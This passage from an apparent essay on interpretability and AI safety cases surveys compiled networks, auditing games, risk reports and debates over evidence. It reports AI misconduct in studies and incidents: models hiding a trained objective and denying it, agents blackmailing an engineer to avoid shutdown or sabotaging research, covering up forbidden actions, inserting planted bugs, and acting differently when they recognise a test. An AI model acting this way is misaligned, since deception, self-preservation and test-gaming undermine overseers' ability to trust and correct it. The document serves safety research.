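| Assumptions | Regularities in the data, together with the learning procedure and the data's origin | Regularities that nobody can see by reading, and knowledge of which ones matter |

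## Networks whose intended behaviour was written down in advance

Sometimes people write down what a network should do before it exists. Researchers then have a record of the intent, which a training explanation can't provide, and can compare it with what they find inside the network. The simplest cases are small networks built to run a known program.

### Compiling a program into weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions match what a transformer can do. Some instructions work on each position in the text separately, as neuron layers do, while others select positions and average the values there, as attention heads do.

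One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first creates a variable that is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, then averages that variable over the positions so far. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations, showing which ones depend on which.
2. Work out every value that each operation could produce.
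3. Translate each operation into neurons or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each one comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Connect them through the residual stream, giving every variable its own reserved dimensions.
6. Write out the tables of weights.

The finished network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one marks each "x", and one holds the answer. An engineer can trace a working part back to an operation in the program, which isn't possible in trained networks. But two of the network's four layers contribute nothing to the calculation. They are there because this architecture alternates attention layers with neuron layers and has to start with attention.

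A perfect reading of a network's weights would recover only the program. For example, a researcher who decoded a compiled network that sorts numbers, including duplicates, would find that it adds a small multiple of each number's position before sorting. If the multiple is 0.1 and positions count from zero, the list 3, 1, 3 becomes 3.0, 1.1, 3.2. The researcher could work out that the addition is there to break ties. They could also work out that it assumes lists of at most ten entries, because whole numbers can end up in the wrong order in longer lists.

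Someone studying only the weights could not discover the alternative that Lindner and colleagues rejected, or their reason for rejecting it, which they recorded in their paper. An earlier program handled ties by comparing positions only when two numbers were equal. The compiler couldn't combine conditions in that way, so they worked around this with addition. If someone later improved the compiler, a maintainer who knew the reason could remove the workaround and its limit on the length of the list.

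Compiled networks are also unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and no two variables share space. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for deviating from the original network's output at any layer. The network for fractions worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. So even this limited training replaced part of a known mechanism. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for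 an interpretability method.

### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Of these, 85 follow programs that Tracr had compiled. The other follows a simplified version, without backup or negative heads, of the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found for choosing between two names.

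One method turns the test used in causal abstraction into a training objective. Researchers write a program that specifies the intended behaviour and assign each of its steps to a part of the network. They run both on one input, then replace the value of one step, and the activity of the matching part, with those from another input. Training penalises the network if its output then differs from the program's.

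A network can satisfy this objective even if parts with no assigned step help compute the answer, because the training never intervenes on those parts. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the answer caused by altering an unassigned part. They trained each of the 16 networks in their main comparison until it passed both tests on every validation example. Unassigned parts rarely affected the output of networks trained with the penalty, but often did in networks trained without it.

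Some unassigned parts did matter when the researchers set their activity to zero instead of replacing it with an average or with activity from another input. The researchers acknowledge that this may mean the circuits aren't entirely true, but many in the field distrust such tests because zero can be a value the network never normally produces. It is a little discouraging that doubt remains even when people train a network to contain one particular circuit.

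Gupta and colleagues then compared five automatic circuit-finding methods on the 16 networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. If we picked one result from each method at random, ACDC's would be better about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, hadn't found a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, did about as well as ACDC. However, training these networks to perfection had left them with very small gradients, which may have handicapped other methods that rely on gradients. The ranking could therefore be different for ordinary networks.

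These scores measure whether a method finds the right connections, not whether anyone could say what those connections compute. A person would still have to work out the program from the connections, and then work out from the program why it was written. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs and the other 59 came from an existing benchmark, so most of them exist only as test cases, and nobody could learn that by studying the circuits.

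### A hidden objective

Each of these networks runs one short program. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a broader objective and tested whether other researchers could find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Developers use their scores in reinforcement learning, so a model can earn a high score by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and not to admit this when asked. The model also exploited the five flaws that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned something general about getting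 high scores from reward models, beyond the 47 behaviours it was trained to show.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not find the objective. The successful teams used a mixture of prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the objective tested what each of eight techniques could contribute.

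A feature that is active both on the model's strange answers and on text about reward models gives investigators a topic to look into, and the training documents then describe the flaws in plain English. Since every winning team had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show that features alone would have been enough. The designers also made the auditors' job easier by putting those documents in the training data. A developer whose model picks up an unwanted objective by accident can't count on finding documents that describe it.

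Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same hidden objective. They found features for the flaws of reward models that were active wherever the text marked the start of the assistant's turn, even when no flaw was relevant. Suppressing these features removed some of the odd behaviour. This is probably the closest match so far between an objective deliberately trained into a language model and features found inside it. But the features don't correspond to the designers' reason for training in the objective, which was to give auditors something to practise on.

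In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They used an AI agent as the investigator instead of human teams, and varied its tools. Some tools that did well on their own didn't help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, so they relied on its behaviour rather than its circuits.

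The agent found behaviours more easily when models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Behaviours were harder to find in models that had been better trained not to confess to them. The model in the original game had learned about reward models from documents, so it may have been a fairly easy case.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar exercise with biased clinical reasoning. An AI auditor tried to identify the bias that researchers had planted in each model, and could use some of its limited turns to run interpretability tools. It identified biases about race most often, then gender, then age. Audits of a model's outputs tended to succeed more when the model mentioned its bias more often in its written reasoning (a strong correlation of 0.79), so internal tools would be most valuable for models that rarely mention their bias.

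### Specifications that give reasons

Some developers of commercial models publish their intentions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It is the final authority on that subject, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar role, and it too explains the purpose of many of its rules.

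Documents that set out a model's intended behaviour contain much of what engineers would expect in a design rationale. For example, Anthropic explains why it generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules. One reason it gives is that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this wouldn't help, might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. The passage gives an intent, a rejected alternative and a reason for rejecting it. The reason rests on an assumption about how training generalises, which researchers can test. Emergent misalignment is some evidence for that assumption.

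An engineer who writes down why a pump has an alarm can point to the line of code that sounds it, but nobody has matched the paragraphs of Anthropic's constitution for Claude to components of the model. The constitution describes how the whole model should behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. To use the constitution as a rationale for something inside Claude, a developer would need evidence that connects a stated reason to a circuit. So far, the best evidence connects stated reasons to behaviour.

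### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. Anthropic's training on good behaviour might have encouraged it by accident, it might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with habits from pre-training. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test scenarios involved using tools. The misbehaviour became less common during further reinforcement learning, which wouldn't be expected if that training were the cause. The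 model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, as though it were continuing a story about some other AI.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
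|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI resists, with more reasoning about ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, but more of them | 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The comparison between 15% and 3% bears most directly on reasons. The AI resisted the temptation in every example in both sets, so the difference came from something else in the answers. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better set by adding instructions that encouraged a model to reflect on ethics while it wrote the examples, then removing those instructions before training. The results were similar when every set had the same number of examples. The model had its private chain of thought switched off, so the reasoning was the explanation it gave openly.

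The advice examples are even more striking because they hardly resemble the test. The user has the dilemma, and the AI only discusses it. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no fine-tuning, so the subject of the conversations can't explain the improvement.

Training on scenarios close to the test also failed to improve results on a broader automated assessment, although it reduced misbehaviour in the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from them. This is a milder version of the problem with the coin that was at the right-hand end of every level, because good scores on familiar cases don't show which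 of several possible lessons a model has learned.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that scored higher on recalling the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they weren't just memorising the text.

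The experiments don't show that the model now behaves well for the reasons given in the constitution. Many of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. The models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they had partly learned the constitution as facts about somebody else. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no complete mechanistic explanation for several of their findings.

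Circuit researchers could test whether a particular reason, such as respect for human oversight, affects a model's decisions. They could find the features that represent that reason and suppress them in a model that has learned not to blackmail people. If the model started to blackmail people while its other abilities stayed intact, that would be evidence that the reason plays a part in its decision. If nothing changed, the reason might affect only what the model writes, although backup components could also hide the effect. The distinction matters because earlier work on refusal found that the direction that causes refusals is separate from the one that represents harm.

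### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

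Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading what the model writes. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what prompted such an action, and they can often make progress without a full account of the model.

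Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from the same company seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method generalised badly, and they presented their best methods as surprising exceptions. Both documents give reasons not to assume that a model has absorbed an intention because its developer wrote it down and trained on it. A developer has to check that separately for each kind of situation, and the constitution can't specify in advance which situations will cause trouble.

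### Choosing the structure before training

Developers could bring a network's mechanism closer to what they intended by choosing some of its internal structure. One approach makes the mechanism easier to read, and another lets them choose where the network will store what it learns.

OpenAI took the first approach with its models whose weights are mostly zero, including the one with the small circuit for closing quotation marks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared these models with ordinary ones that predicted text equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller, and removing those circuits severely damaged performance.

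*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Explaining a single weight is difficult because it can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, which rules out training a leading commercial model this way. Gao and colleagues have tried to avoid this problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. If that works at scale, researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the one people use, though their conclusions would depend on the translation being accurate.

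Even a fully readable sparse model would not show why its developer wanted it to behave as it does, just as the infusion pump's code shows what the alarm does but not why anybody wanted it. Sparsity helps with questions of intent only indirectly, by making each part easier to compare with a separate statement of what the developer wanted.

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, is an example of the second approach. The developer labels some training examples and decides which part of the network may learn from them. For a unit with activity *a*, the method replaces its output with

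*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*)

Here stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but gradient descent treats it as a fixed number. The output is therefore *a* whatever the value of *m*, and only the gradient changes. With *m* = 1 the example affects the weights behind the unit normally, and with *m* = 0 it has no effect on them through that unit.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. During training, they let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the other 16, and added a penalty that encouraged the two halves to specialise. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 well, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The result barely varied over 20 runs, so a developer could have correctly said before each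 run what each half would be for. By contrast, when a network learns modular addition, its starting weights largely decide which frequencies it uses.

The boundaries are less clear in language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream. Raising the value of that dimension made the model write about California. But the dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed there. They call this absorption, and it is useful when nobody can label every relevant example.

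Researchers used gradient routing to remove knowledge from a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, directed what the model learned from stories about forests and trees into those neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the knowledge more effectively than retraining the model without the labelled stories. Deleting the neurons also damaged the model's other abilities somewhat, which the researchers corrected with a little further training. The largest model they tested had 0.7 billion weights, so it is hard to judge from these experiments how much performance a leading model would lose. Anthropic has since tested a related idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), listed on its *Alignment Science Blog*. The method puts knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses into modules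 that a developer can switch on or off.

Of all these methods, gradient routing comes closest to giving part of a trained network a design rationale. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, the extra neurons have an intended function, because the developers selected them to hold a certain kind of knowledge and planned to delete them. The developers can also explain why they didn't just filter the data, and say they assumed the labelled stories were typical enough for the neurons to absorb the same kind of knowledge from the unlabelled ones. This rationale covers what the neurons are for but not how they work, and absorption means they may also hold knowledge the developers wanted to keep.

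## What circuit evidence can support in a safety case

Gradient routing lets a developer state in advance what a few neurons are for, but almost no circuits in today's models have such a rationale. Circuits can still be evidence in a safety case. How much they contribute depends on the claim, as we can see by replacing the infusion pump's one line of code with a trained network.

### A pump with a trained alarm

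Suppose the new pump receives two numbers: the flow rate that the nurse has set, and the drug's concentration, which comes from a barcode on the bag. A network with a single unit turns them into a score, and the alarm sounds whenever the score is above zero:

score = *w* · flow + *v* · concentration + *b*

Gradient descent sets *w*, *v* and *b* using records of past infusions, which doctors have labelled as overdoses if the patient received more than 125 mg/h. The pharmacy has only ever stocked the drug at 1 mg/ml. After training, an engineer reads the three numbers and divides them all by *w*, which is positive, so this doesn't affect when the alarm sounds:

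score = flow − 62.5 · concentration − 62.5

At 1 mg/ml, the score is above zero exactly when the flow is above 125 ml/h, just as in the original code.

The developers want to argue that the nurse will get a warning whenever a patient receives more than 125 mg/h. They might make these claims:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| More than 125 mg/h is dangerous, and the pump should warn the nurse, not stop | A human decision, informed by medical evidence |
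| Every bag contains the drug at 1 mg/ml | A human decision by the pharmacy, which the developers assume will stay the same |
| The doctors labelled the training examples by dose, and every example used 1 mg/ml | Training records |
| At 1 mg/ml, the alarm sounds at every setting above 125 ml/h and at no other setting | Testing |
| The alarm depends on flow and concentration through the formula above | Circuit evidence |

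If the pharmacy switches to 2 mg/ml, the claim about the bags becomes false and the argument fails. The other four claims are still true, but the test result no longer covers how the hospital uses the pump.

The formula does cover it. At 2 mg/ml the score is flow − 187.5, so the alarm stays silent up to 187.5 ml/h, a dose of 375 mg/h. The threshold should have dropped to 62.5 ml/h, but it rose. The original code, which ignored concentration, would at least have sounded the alarm above 250 mg/h.

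The training records explain this odd result. The concentration was 1 in every example, so changing *v* had the same effect on the score as changing *b*, and gradient descent moved both by the same amount at every step. If both started at zero, each ended with half of the 125. Other starting values would have split it differently and produced a different threshold at 2 mg/ml.

So the circuit evidence predicts what happens in a condition that nobody had tested. A tester who thought to enter a concentration of 2 could have found the same fault in a minute. But testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Ten readings with 100 possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to test at a billion per second. Someone who understands the mechanism can choose which combinations to try.

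The weights can't show what the threshold should be. The engineer can tell that 187.5 is wrong for limiting either the drug or the fluid, but has to ask someone which of the two the designers wanted to limit. Circuit evidence can therefore help with two of the three Overarching Properties, Correctness and Innocuity, but not with Intent.

The pump example also makes circuit evidence look stronger than it usually is, because the pump's formula describes the whole network. In a language model, a claim about a circuit would cover only a few features on a limited set of prompts, and several circuits might fit the same experiments.

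### Proofs that use the mechanism

When researchers understand a whole network, they can turn the explanation into a mathematical guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 151 networks, trained with different seeds, were right on an average of 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

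Each network has one attention head, which gives any number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1. A number therefore gets over 200,000 times as much attention as one that is ten lower. The head then copies what it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

The simplest way to prove that a network is accurate is to run it on every list. A compact proof instead uses a shorter calculation on the weights, plus a general argument that the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The calculation assumes the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

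| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use nearly all of the explanation | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on attention taking a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on the lists 7, 20, 7, 12 and 3, 20, 3, 12, then it is also right on 7, 20, 3, 12. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst member of the group each time.

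Understanding how a network works can improve a guarantee without adding work. Suppose two parts of a network both contribute to the right answer's lead. When the largest number is odd, the first part adds 0 and the second adds 10, and when it is even, they swap. The second part also varies by up to 1 for unrelated reasons, so the lead is never below 9. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, which is too low to guarantee that the right answer wins. But if we know that the second part depends mainly on the largest number, we can add its average for each largest number to the first part's contribution. This sum is always 10, and subtracting 1 for the variation gives 9. Without this trick, the guarantee in the last row of the table drops from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same amount of arithmetic.

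None of these proofs depends on why the networks came to work this way. They concern particular finished weights and would hold even if a compiler had written them. Other researchers have proved guarantees about training procedures. People must still formally define the right answer and specify which inputs count. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but for the pump, a proof that the alarm agrees with the doctors' labels at 1 mg/ml would remain valid even during the overdoses at 2 mg/ml.

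The guarantees are also weak by the standards of safety engineering. A proof that a network is at least 95.3% accurate still allows for errors on nearly 790,000 lists, when the network actually gets around 13,000 wrong. For now, the method may be most useful for grading explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it, since accurate explanations lead to tighter bounds and simple ones to shorter proofs.

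Gross and colleagues identify small unexplained errors as the main obstacle to larger networks. In a real network these errors may partly cancel, but a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to extend the method to language models, contains a formula that shows the problem:

ε(*l*) ≤ *K*(*l*) · ε(*l* − 1) + δ(*l*)

ε(*l*) is the largest possible gap between the explanation and the network's real activity at layer *l*. *K*(*l*) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ(*l*) is the new error that arises there. If each layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the limit goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

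That work used a crosscoder, which describes the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for a particular task, whereas a crosscoder could in principle supply a proof for any model it describes. When the researchers tried this on a story-writing model with 33 million weights, they obtained meaningful bounds for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. One source of error was that several features affect the same neuron at once. When they penalised this while training the crosscoder, the strongest feature at each neuron could retain 60% of a layer's performance on its own, up from 10%. But the model is tiny by commercial standards, so there is no prospect yet of a useful proof about a product like Claude.

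### Internal evidence in risk reports

Without proofs, developers have to combine many weaker kinds of evidence. They publish much of it in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests at release, and in risk reports, which argue that the overall risk is at a particular level.

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible, mainly because of the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models and the monitoring of its use. It made little use of evidence from the model's internals. To show that the model wasn't pretending to be unreliable, the company relied on continuity with earlier models, and wrote that without this it would have hoped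 to rely more on the model's internals. Anthropic reports that METR, an independent evaluator, and a team inside the company reviewed the argument and agreed with the level of risk, but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

By early 2026 internal evidence had a larger role. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught harmful goals active in many contexts, but did not expect it to catch goals active only in situations nobody had studied. It also wrote that it didn't understand its models' internals well enough to settle the question from them alone, and compared its position with that of neuroscientists, who can't yet rule out that a person is lying.

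Researchers have also used internal evidence for the narrower job of checking the tests themselves. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so researchers suppress the internal patterns associated with that recognition and run the test again. For Opus 4.6, they ran most of the evaluations that mattered to the argument with and without suppression. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, reported that suppression modestly increased some bad behaviour, such as following harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic still relied mainly on monitored use by its own staff, because real work contains no test to recognise. It had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably reveal hidden bad behaviour.

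This seems a good use of an intervention. The claim is only that the results don't depend much on whether the model recognises the test, so nobody needs to know what the suppressed patterns are for or how they arose.

Other claims go further beyond the evidence. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that features related to concealment and manipulation were active during some forbidden actions. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from such analyses that the model is "aware" that its reckless actions are transgressive. This is worrying because it counts against the idea that the model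 only makes innocent mistakes. But people choose a feature's label, as the dispute over the "refusal direction" showed, and a feature for rule-breaking could be active without influencing the decision to break a rule.

Anthropic has also tested its auditing on models with planted problems. In the exercise it reported with Mythos Preview, researchers had trained a model to put bugs in code only after it had worked with the same memory file across several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour, but the company's monitoring of real use detected it, and its checks on training data flagged the examples that had produced it.

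Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment (goals or behaviour at odds with what the developer wants) is very unlikely to be present throughout a model without anyone knowing. Four claims support it, covering the company's earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Two of the four are about what training tends to produce. This is a reasonable use of a training explanation, because it supports a claim about what is probably absent from the model and doesn't have to give anyone's reasons for a particular circuit.

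The August report also explained that the company had become less certain about alignment because incidents had come to light involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives this uncertainty as the reason for rating the risk of catastrophic harm "low" rather than "very low". None of the earlier evidence, from inside or outside the models, had ruled out such incidents.

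The latest dispute is about how to interpret internal signs of test awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice, and 43% of transcripts reached it, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, since a safety argument needs the size of the effect. Even a 1% rate would be alarming if awareness turned sabotage into good behaviour, whereas 43% would be harmless if it changed only the wording of answers.

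### What would be enough

Amodei wants interpretability to provide a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it by further training and scan it again. In 2025 he said he was betting strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, because a deceptive model can lie when asked whether it is deceptive.

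On this view, a clean scan would be strong evidence if the scan rarely misses anything. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive and the scan never raises a false alarm. If it catches 95% of deceptive models, a clean result reduces the chance of deception from 10% to about 0.6%. If it catches only half, the chance is still about 5%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate only on models with known problems, such as those in auditing games, and those problems may be easier to catch than ones that arise by accident. Even with a perfect scan, it might be hard to decide whether some reasoning counts as misaligned, as Anthropic noted in its update on Mythos Preview.

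Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to share much of this hope. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that neither internal nor behavioural methods are on course to make superintelligent AI highly reliable, by which he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Evidence of deception would be useful, but it is very hard to prove that a model has no circuit for deception, because researchers may have missed it. In the comments, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another replied that the explanations so far account for more like 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address.

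Nanda would settle for several imperfect methods that fail in different ways. If tests miss 10% of dangerous models and internal checks miss 30%, the two together would miss only 3%, provided their failures are independent. If the internal checks catch only what the tests catch, the two together still miss 10%. Independence is doubtful for goals that appear only in rare situations, because both methods usually examine a model on chosen prompts, which may not include those situations.

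Nanda also prefers methods simpler than circuits. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness, where simply adding or subtracting a pattern of activity was more effective than complex methods. He values a method if it improves results on a safety-related task, whether or not anyone fully understands the mechanism.

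Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They argue that because an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the unusual cases, where much of the risk lies. They also say the research has so far produced little for the effort. In one study, DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

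The compact proofs support part of this argument, since the guarantee fell from 99.92% to 70.2% as the proofs got shorter. But a safety argument doesn't always need to explain a whole model. A short claim, such as that the pump's alarm threshold rises with concentration, can be true and important.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept evidence at a higher level than circuits. They want developers to set safety objectives, then measure and adjust the patterns of activity across many neurons that represent properties such as honesty. This avoids tracing circuits, but someone still has to work out what each pattern represents, as with the refusal direction.

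Some engineers and researchers think that testing and operating limits can be enough for a safety case, without any account of the internals. For the pump, the manufacturer could fit a lock that rejects any bag whose barcode doesn't show 1 mg/ml. The network would then never receive a concentration of 2, and the test results would be enough. European aviation regulators similarly ask for evidence about a trained component's data, training and tests. *AI control* is the equivalent approach for models that might work against their developers. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* explains that it usually assumes methods for detecting bad intentions will fail, and relies mostly on showing what a model can't do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) likewise sketches how evaluations could support a safety case about models that secretly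 pursue their own goals. But one of three sketches that Anthropic published in 2024, for more dangerous future models, relied on mechanistic interpretability.

Under this approach, evidence is sufficient if it shows that a model can't cause serious harm within its limits and that those limits will hold. Someone still has to choose the right limits, and only an engineer who knew that concentration mattered would think of the lock on the pump. The limits also become harder to defend as developers give models more freedom. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was considering, and the company wrote that it couldn't rule out any of them based on restricted access alone.

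*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Feakins et al., 2026) proposes directly assessing a developer's understanding of its model, in addition to testing the finished model. Its case study covers models that only pretend to share their developers' aims and could help make weapons of mass destruction.

A reviewer could test the developers' understanding of the pump by asking them to predict, before anyone tries a 2 mg/ml bag, the rate at which the alarm would sound. A team that had only tested the pump at 1 mg/ml might guess 62.5 ml/h, because a sensible designer would want that, while a team that had read the weights would correctly answer 187.5 ml/h.
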